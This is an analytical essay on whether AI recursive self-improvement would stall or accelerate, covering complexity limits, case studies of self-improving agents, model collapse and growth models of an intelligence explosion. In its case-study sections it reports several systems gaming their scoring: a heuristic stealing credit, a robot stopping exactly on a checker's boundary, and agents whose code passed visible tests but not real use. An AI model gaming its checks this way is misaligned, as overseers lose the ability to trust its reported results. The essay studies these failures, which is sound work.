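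This kind of practice has no obvious stopping point at the human level, and chess and Go programs went well past it. But a million games of Go contain no information about whether a drug is safe, and a model can't always predict by reasoning alone how a much larger model will turn out. Benthall is right that a machine needs new data to answer questions like these.

### Problems that are hard for every machine

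Training on checkable problems works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. One of the biggest open questions in computer science is whether this gap is real or whether people just haven't found the right methods. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the gap with Sudoku, where a puzzle can take a long time to solve but a solution takes seconds to check.

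P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. If the reverse were true, P would equal NP, and a computer could solve in polynomial time any problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP.

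The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. The task is to set n true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition names a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must match. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, about a billion for 30 variables and about 10^30 for 100. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more variables in the same time by this method. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP.

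Some of the work of improving AI involves problems like this, such as arranging the parts of a chip or assigning a program's variables to memory. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that even dividing limited thinking time among several problems can be NP-complete. Yampolskiy argues that if P does not equal NP, machines will only ever find approximate solutions to some problems, and better approximations will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

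The second half of that argument does not follow, because people have found much better approximate methods without new hardware, and a smarter machine might find more. Approximate answers are also often good enough. A delivery route 1% longer than the shortest wastes very little fuel, and engineers have designed chips with billions of transistors without finding the best possible layout. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many cases that come up in practice are easier.

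The computer scientists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) write in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that they are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, for which P = NP would still be needed. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and checking them, but less than five years later it was finding proofs itself.

People cannot solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT either, so these cases do not explain why machines would stop at the human level. Complexity could still slow machines down later if every improvement required an almost perfect solution to an ever larger problem, but nobody has shown that improving AI requires this.

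### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Before October 2026, the best methods for 3-SAT took roughly 1.3^n steps, which is much better than 2^n but still exponential. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed a limit to such improvements. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed number c greater than zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but could be false even if P ≠ NP.

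OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026, that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. OpenAI's agents had written about 9,000 times as many to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain, the main part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is

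2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The O allows for a constant factor. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c, which is what "subexponential" means here. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant factor of 1, the exponent for 65,536 variables is n itself, which is no better than trying every combination. For 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits, the exponent is still half of n.

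The actual algorithm is even less practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a problem. Fortnow and Gasarch expect that no version will ever beat the standard practical method for 3-SAT.

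The result also does not provide faster methods for every problem in NP. Translating a route-planning problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the speedup is lost. The result refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis as well, since that is a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems had assumed one hypothesis or the other, so their conclusions, though possibly still true, are now unsupported.

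The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one supposed barrier to self-improvement, but it doesn't let any AI system train its successor faster. It matters more as a warning about how people judge what is impossible. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the failure of many researchers to find fast methods as one reason to believe such conjectures, while noting that this is not mathematical evidence. The hypothesis had survived for 27 years before two AI systems refuted it within weeks of each other.

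P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about algebraic calculations. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) said he had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after these proofs.

Proving whether P equals NP would not settle how far AI can improve itself. If P equals NP, the fastest method might still take n^100 steps, which is 10^100 for a problem of size 10. Basu and Sabin likewise caution that a proof might not provide a usable shortcut. If P does not equal NP, machines can still use approximations, as engineers do now.

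### Would every self-improving system end up the same?

One of Yampolskiy's examples does stop improving almost immediately. It is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it worked on its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second time and soon nothing, for a total of about 24%. It removes waste but keeps doing the same job in much the same way. To improve further, a system would have to come up with a different approach.

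Yampolskiy also suggests that a system might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. As the system improved, it might need ever more intelligence to understand itself. But AI developers have repeatedly built better models without understanding how the weights produce the behaviour. A machine could improve itself in the same way, with the same risk of unpleasant surprises.

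If self-improvement has an upper limit, Yampolskiy expects different systems to end up with the same design, an idea he calls "RSI Convergence Theory". They would reach the limit by different routes, then shorten their code to run faster until they arrived at the shortest program with the greatest possible intelligence. That program would resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the best action by considering every computable explanation of what it has observed. No real computer can run AIXI exactly.

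The weak point is the assumption that shorter code runs faster. A chess program that searches every possible game is short but far too slow to use, and a much longer program can play well in seconds. Systems that needed quick answers might therefore settle on quite different designs. Yampolskiy also allows that systems would not converge on the same design if intelligence had no upper limit, if several equally short programs were equally good, or if the systems specialised in different environments. He thinks that if there is a limit, today's systems are probably very far below it, and that a machine that reached it would still seem superintelligent to people.

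## Which programs have improved themselves, and where did the gains stop?

Programs have been rewriting parts of themselves since the late 1970s, and some can now do it for days without help. It is much rarer for one improvement to make the next one easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a gain as recursive if the system helps to produce its successor and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. It defines recursive self-improvement as a chain of such gains.

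Suppose an agent spends 100 hours of computing time rewriting itself, and its score on a coding test rises from 20% to 30%. If the new version needs only 80 hours to reach 40%, the agent seems to have become better at improving itself, which would be a recursive gain. If it needs 150 hours, its score has still improved, but its ability to improve itself doesn't seem to have. Neither result would be conclusive, because the second ten points may be harder or easier to gain than the first ten.

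*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a "swap test". The old and new versions of a program each try to improve an identical copy of the same starting system on the same budget, and researchers compare the results. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems that their developers described as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better method of improvement, but only four of the 26 had run a swap test with matched budgets.

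### Before language models

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO in the late 1970s. The program could use its heuristics, or rules of thumb, to invent and revise other heuristics, including the ones it used for inventing. In 1981 Lenat had it design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. The fleet won, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new design after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win, because he had gone through the program's results between runs and weeded out bad ideas.

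One heuristic in Lenat's EURISKO earned a high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. The program eventually stopped producing useful new ideas, and in 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge he thought such programs lacked. Nobody measured whether EURISKO's later improvements took less work than its early ones, but a program with strong recursive gains should have improved faster over time instead of stalling.

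DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, went much further in a narrower field. In 2017, after four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a chess program that was already far better than any human. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. But people had written its learning method, and that method stayed the same. Its rating rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as further gains took more training.

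AlphaZero therefore fails Sunehag's test, and its skill at chess did not help design a better AlphaZero. A fixed method still took it far above human ability at board games.

### Rewriting the code around a model

A language model usually runs inside a scaffold, a program that writes the model's prompts and processes its answers. Many recent self-improving systems rewrite the scaffold and leave the model's weights unchanged, because researchers can test a new scaffold without training a new model.

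*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) started with a short program that asked a language model for several improved versions of a piece of code and kept the best one. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues then had the program improve its own code, and repeated this with each new version. With GPT-4, the average result on fresh examples of a puzzle improved over the first three rounds. A version from the fourth round also beat the original on five other kinds of puzzle. The average score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

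Both versions started from the same solutions and had the same budget, so the new one really was better at improving puzzle solutions. Zelikman and colleagues point out that it was not necessarily better at improving itself. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, repeated rounds made the program worse. The loop needed a model that was already good enough, which it could not produce.

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a whole coding agent. It started with a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies its own failures, chooses a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark,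 up from 20%. Its new features included a more precise editing tool and a routine for trying several solutions and choosing between them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts switched off. The table includes results on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
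| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from tasks that also guided the search. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, so some of the apparent gain probably came from choosing agents that happened to suit those tasks.

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the original agent made all the changes, and by 30 when the agents modified themselves. The 11-point difference suggests a recursive gain, but this isn't a swap test, because the two runs were soon working on different agents. The archive mattered more than self-modification. An agent that modified itself but always built on its newest version gained only three points, since one bad change could spoil everything that followed.

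The SWE-bench agent's new features also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot beat its starting version by only a little over one point with each of two Claude models.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests self-improvement with AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, five of them in the first half. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years.

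Some of the seven successes may have been luck. Chen and colleagues calculated that a loop that tries 99 useless changes will keep about four of them by chance, if the errors in the scores are independent. Two more runs of AIDE² kept two and four changes. The better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues also deserve credit for repeating the run, since only 22% of the 90 studies in the census reported two or more runs of the whole loop with independent checks on the results.

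All seven rewrites had come from the hand-built agent. To test whether an improved agent would be better at rewriting agents, Srikanth and colleagues had the version from step 47 and the hand-built agent each work on the same starting code for 50 steps, three times each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the hand-built one. AIDE² had produced an agent that was better at research, but three runs each were too few to show whether it was also better at improving other agents, and more runs would have cost too much.

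The system in *MetaRSI / RSI2* passed a swap test. It can change its training data, scaffold and model weights, and a higher-level part revises how it chooses those changes. With the same budget, the original improver raised the score of one copy of a system by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the score of an identical copy by 7.2 points, almost 50% more. This meets Sunehag's standard for one step, on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The test does not show whether a second update would help as much as the first.

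Two other studies in the census compared several generations of improvers from the same starting point, and the later generations did better. Neither study reported that the generations had equal budgets, so the later ones may have done better partly because they used more compute.

### Changing the models themselves

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. Language models write new variations, another program scores them, and the models build on the best ones in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up some of the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, the family of models that writes its variations. Google DeepMind reported that this made those multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time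 by 1%.

AlphaEvolve had therefore helped produce the next version of the model it ran on. But it would take about 69 separate savings of 1% to halve the training time, and faster training does not in itself make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving. The feedback loop is real but very weak, and it doesn't establish a recursive gain.

AlphaEvolve also depends on people. A programmer has to provide the instructions, a starting program and the scoring program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The mathematicians and other experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used it to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal signals.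 It closed about half the gap between a simple probe and the best possible one, but the researchers had to find out why its probes did worse on fresh data than in the scores it was optimising.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training program for a small language model. The agent changed the program, trained the model for five minutes, and kept the change if the model got better at predicting text. It tried about 700 changes in two days, and about 20 of them helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had tested them on.

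This is useful automated AI research, but the improvement stops after one step. The small model can't run experiments, and the large commercial model behind the agent did not improve. A recursive gain would require using the agent's discoveries to train its successor, which costs far more than a two-hour run.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports successive generations of a model. The same model carries out tasks, judges the results and improves the procedure for doing the work. In a swap test, the first new generation was better than the original model at improving procedures. However, one of the two outside judges was a model that had also written the practice tasks, and scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that used executable tests. The new generation may have become better at producing work that judges rate highly without becoming much better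 at the work itself.

### Why the gains stop

A scaffold, the code around a model, can help the model use what it knows, but the model's weights limit what it can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised an agent's SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% in two weeks, over 80 rounds of rewriting the agent's scaffold. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on the full version of the same benchmark. The scores come from different sets of tasks and are not strictly comparable, but the newer model clearly brought a larger improvement than rewriting the scaffold around an older one.

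Changing the weights is slower, because testing each idea takes a training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reduces the number of runs by training a model mostly on predicted gains, with a few real runs to keep the predictions accurate. This saves compute only as long as the predictions remain accurate for changes unlike those already tried.

The part that proposes changes often stays fixed too. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes an agent that tunes model training and passes its instructions and tools on to later generations, which revise them. The procedure that writes the revisions never changes. The agent can accumulate useful tricks, but any flaws in the procedure will affect every generation.

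Most systems also judge a rewrite by a single overall score, which gives little information about why it worked, so it is hard to identify the change that helped and build on it. Working out the cause afterwards is difficult too. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites a study of failures in groups of agents, in which automatic methods identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

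People usually write the score, and a system can raise it without getting much closer to what they wanted. Chen and colleagues collected 24 studies in which gains inside the loop carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The table shows four of these studies.

| What the system improved | Inside the loop | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (Mendel Gödel Machine) | Rose from 50.8% to 93.2% | Gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks |
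| Agent scaffold (one variant of RRSI) | Reached 92.8, the highest of any variant | Stayed within a point of the original scaffold |
| Analysis of heart recordings (ECG-RSI) | Error fell from 39.6% to 21.3% in three rounds | Gained 13.07, then 3.01, then 0.38 points |
| Robot skills | New skills repeatedly passed their tests | The robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds |

The heart-recording results resemble Chalmers's example of a chain of machines that levels off because each gain is a fraction of the last. The first three gains add up to 16.5 points, and if the later ones kept shrinking at the same pace, the total would never reach 17. But the gains may have shrunk because there was less left to improve, rather than because the method was getting worse at improving the model.

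In the robot study, the checking program counted the arm as having reached an object if it got as far as an imaginary sphere around the object. The system learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. EURISKO's credit-stealing heuristic had exploited its scoring rule in much the same way about 45 years earlier. People had to repair the software around the robot about twice for every skill the system kept.

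Gaming can decrease as a system improves. Srikanth and colleagues had AIDE² choose rewrites by a score that the agent under revision could not see. They then tested its agents on writing fast code for graphics chips, a task not used in the selection. The share of cases in which the code did well on the visible test but lost its advantage in real use fell from 55% to 32%. In one case, the system repaired a broken scoring program that it could have exploited. A hidden score seems to help, but 32% is still a high rate of gaming for an agent that is supposed to judge its own successors.

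### Is self-training like copying a photocopy?

Another objection is that a model trained on its own output will get worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

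When models learn from documents written by earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a model trained only on those documents has no way to recover it.

In the experiment, each generation's output replaced the original data, but developers have no reason to throw the original data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it, the decline was much milder. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. In their mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten generations. If each generation's output is instead added to the real data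 and all earlier output, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times its original size. They found the same contrast when they trained language models.

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that selecting the better outputs, even with an imperfect checker, could prevent collapse and produce a model better than the one that wrote the data. AlphaZero is the extreme case because it learned chess only from its own games, with the rules determining who won each one. The photocopier comparison leaves out the fact that a training program can check its outputs and discard the bad ones.

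The gains then depend on the checker. In one experiment Chen and colleagues describe, a model learned from its own judgements of its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes, so adding more judges would not have solved the problem.

Developers have mostly built self-improving systems where reliable checks already exist. *MetaRSI / RSI2* counted 55 working self-improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 were in fields where the check was an automatic test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a reported result. History, philosophy and economics had none. AI research falls in between, because a program can reliably score only some of the work.

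## How strong must the feedback be for progress to accelerate by itself?

When AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, AI was improving AI, but the saving did very little to bring about the next one. Economists use growth equations to work out how strong such feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up without more people or machines. The simplest equation is

rate of progress = k × A^n

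A is the level of the technology, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent n describes how strong the feedback is. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^n.

When n is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress. The technology has twice as far to go to its next doubling but moves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. For other values of n, each doubling takes 2^(1−n) times as long as the last, which is 0.87 times if n is 1.2 and 1.15 times if n is 0.8. These small differences compound over successive doublings. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

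| n | Time for the first ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 years | 81 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |

With n at 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With n at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so real progress would have to stop following the equation before then.

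### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that includes two reasons for progress to slow down. With L as the number of researchers and δ (delta) as a constant for their productivity, it is

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for the effort lost when many people work at the same time, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 1.32 times as long as the last.

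With a fixed number of researchers, n is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because the population did too.

AI could change this, because better software would also add researchers. Suppose AI can do all the research that people do, and A measures how many AI researchers a given amount of compute can run. With a fixed amount of compute C, the AI workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

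rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so n = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, n is 1.2. If the two values are the other way round, n is 0.8.

Equivalently, the returns to research, r = λ/β, must be above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling cumulative research input multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The same computers can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Only twice as many would be needed to complete the next doubling of research input in the same time, so progress speeds up.

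The conditions n > 1 and r > 1 are equivalent, but n and r are different numbers. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but n is only 1.1 and progress accelerates more slowly. Authors use the letter r for both. Ord uses it for the exponent, called n here, while Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses it for the ratio. An r of 1.5 in Forethought's sense could be an r of 1.2 in Ord's.

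Jones's equation puts no ceiling on how far software can improve. Forethought, a research organisation, adds one by lowering r a little with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, r falls to 1 after ten doublings, so progress would speed up until efficiency had grown about a thousandfold and then slow down. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a discovery that raised the ceiling could start a new period of acceleration.

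### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If growth in the equation with A^n is faster than exponential in the long run, A reaches infinity at a definite date. In August 2026, Ord showed that this follows from the equation and need not be true of other kinds of feedback. For example, if the rate of progress is proportional to A × log(A), A grows faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date.

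In that case, the number of doublings grows exponentially. Suppose A starts at 2, which is one doubling from 1, and the number of doublings doubles every year. A would reach 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over the first four years and pass 4 billion in the fifth. Ord thinks feedback might take this form if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, because they could use each other's results.

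Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call growth whose rate keeps rising without limit a "Type I growth explosion". In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. With smooth equations like the ones above, growth even slightly faster than exponential is usually Type II, since an exponent of just 1.001 makes output infinite in finite time.

The model leaves much more room once it includes the generation time, the time one system needs to produce its improved successor. A laboratory has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can do any research, but smooth equations treat every tiny improvement as if it helped with the next one immediately.

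Suppose each generation takes three months, and the feedback is so strong that each new system's capability equals the previous system's capability plus its square. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and about 10^52 by the end of the second. No real technology could grow like this, but even here capability stays finite at every date, because only four generations fit into a year. If capability grew continuously with the same feedback, it would reach infinity after three months.

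Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. If each generation takes half as long as the last, from 3 months to 1.5 to 0.75, all the generations fit into six months. Chalmers's machines that double in speed are an example. The size of each improvement then hardly matters, and adding 1 to capability each time would be enough. If the times instead shrink as 3, 3/2, 3/3 and 3/4 months, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite.

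Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Better pretraining methods take months to design, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

Progress could still be very fast even if the generation time had a lower limit. If each generation doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold a year to 4,096-fold a year. At that limit, growth would be exponential until something else slowed it down. Ord's result is a good reason to doubt predictions of infinite growth, but it gives little reason to doubt a sudden jump in AI capability.

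*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that delay limits acceleration. Its reproduction number compares the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. If that number is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to feed back, the effect of a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months. Adding compute or researchers cannot raise that limit unless it shortens the delay, but it can speed up ordinary progress. Rapid progress alone therefore does not show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

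### Why efficiency is not intelligence

In the model behind the formula n = 1 + λ − β, A measures how many AI researchers the available computers can run. A could rise a millionfold without any of those researchers becoming cleverer than the first, so Ord calls the process an "efficiency explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he notes that someone still has to model that effect.

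Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises the standard model for letting quantity replace quality. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do. Progress depends on "efficiency", the amount of research each unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, and on "capability", the share of tasks it can do. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough.

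If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, made the same point about whole economies, where growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by no more than

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

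where s is the share of tasks AI can do. The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, research can become at most ten times as productive, as in the earlier example of a project with ten stages. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold.

If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. A laboratory whose AI systems do the work of 5,000 researchers alongside 1,000 people cannot get more than 6,000 researchers' worth of output, however many tasks the AI learns. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

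This improves on the standard model, but it still doesn't fully represent intelligence. Within each task, Tadepalli treats one outstanding result as equivalent to a larger number of adequate ones. An AI that was far better than any human at choosing experiments would therefore count only as more efficient. The model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, and it leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

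Even with a better model, researchers would have to choose a measure of intelligence, and some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, Ord points out that an agent would have an infinite time horizon on METR's measure if it were perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

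### Adding up the feedback

The framework that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 uses elasticities, so it does not need an exact equation for every step from better algorithms to faster research. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The growth exponent n is an elasticity because it gives the percentage change in the rate of progress when A rises by 1%.

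An improvement in efficiency can affect later research by several routes. Multiplying the elasticities along a route gives its strength, and adding the strengths of all the routes gives the total feedback. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 2% more capable on some scale, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3%. The strength of this route is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Efficiency also affects research directly, because past discoveries change how hard the next ones are. In Jones's model the elasticity of this direct effect is 1 − β, which is also 0.6 if β is 0.4. The total is then 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress in efficiency accelerates.

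Thorstad asked which scale of intelligence people mean when they predict an explosion, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the result here. On a scale where the same improvement counted as 4% instead of 2%, a 1% rise in capability would speed up progress by only 0.15%, and the product would still be 0.6.

Bottlenecks weaken one or more of the links. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and the compute for experiments stays fixed. In the kind of model Forethought uses, doubling the AI workforce then multiplies total research input by only about 1.4. The strength of the capability route falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the total falls to 0.9, so progress slows instead of accelerating. A shortage of good training data or human judgement could weaken the feedback in the same way.

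Training compute could be a bottleneck too, because some better methods help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become. They suggest that developers may have found so many such methods because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers who knew their compute would stay fixed might look for and find different methods.

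Feedback can also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 hours of computing time, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it a million times faster saves less than another five. Some improvements are also limited in size. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly uses up the improvements it is good at finding.

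### Better at AI research, but not at everything else

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI might become extremely good at speeding up code and tuning training runs, where a computer can check the results, while improving much more slowly at managing a company or settling a legal dispute.

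That could produce self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency without producing superintelligence, which also requires broad capabilities. The outcome depends on whether later gains in efficiency add as much to broad capabilities as earlier ones did. They might add less if, for instance, those capabilities depend on data that is hard to get. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make its successors much broader.

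In economic models, Trammell and Korinek similarly found that automating research and development would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one. Automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research.

AI companies can also strengthen the feedback by spending their revenue on more compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. Software feedback with a total strength of 0.9 might therefore still lead to acceleration if extra revenue adds enough to it. That would probably take longer, since companies cannot add chips and power supplies as quickly as they can change a program.

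*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that laboratories can strengthen each other's feedback enough for the group to pass the threshold, even if none of them would alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration by itself, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two. Measurements at a single laboratory could therefore miss some of the feedback.

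### How much depends on the choice of equation?

Knowing that feedback exists is not enough to choose a growth equation. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The equation with A^n assumes that the exponent n stays the same from today's systems to superintelligence, which nobody can check in advance.

Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An exponent above 1 today might fall as software approached a ceiling, and one below 1 might rise once AI could do the remaining research tasks. Ord therefore treats such measurements as limited evidence. Even a rising growth rate would not prove that an explosion was coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an A^n equation fitted to that growth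 might suggest that capability would become infinite in a finite time. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would still be finite at every future date.

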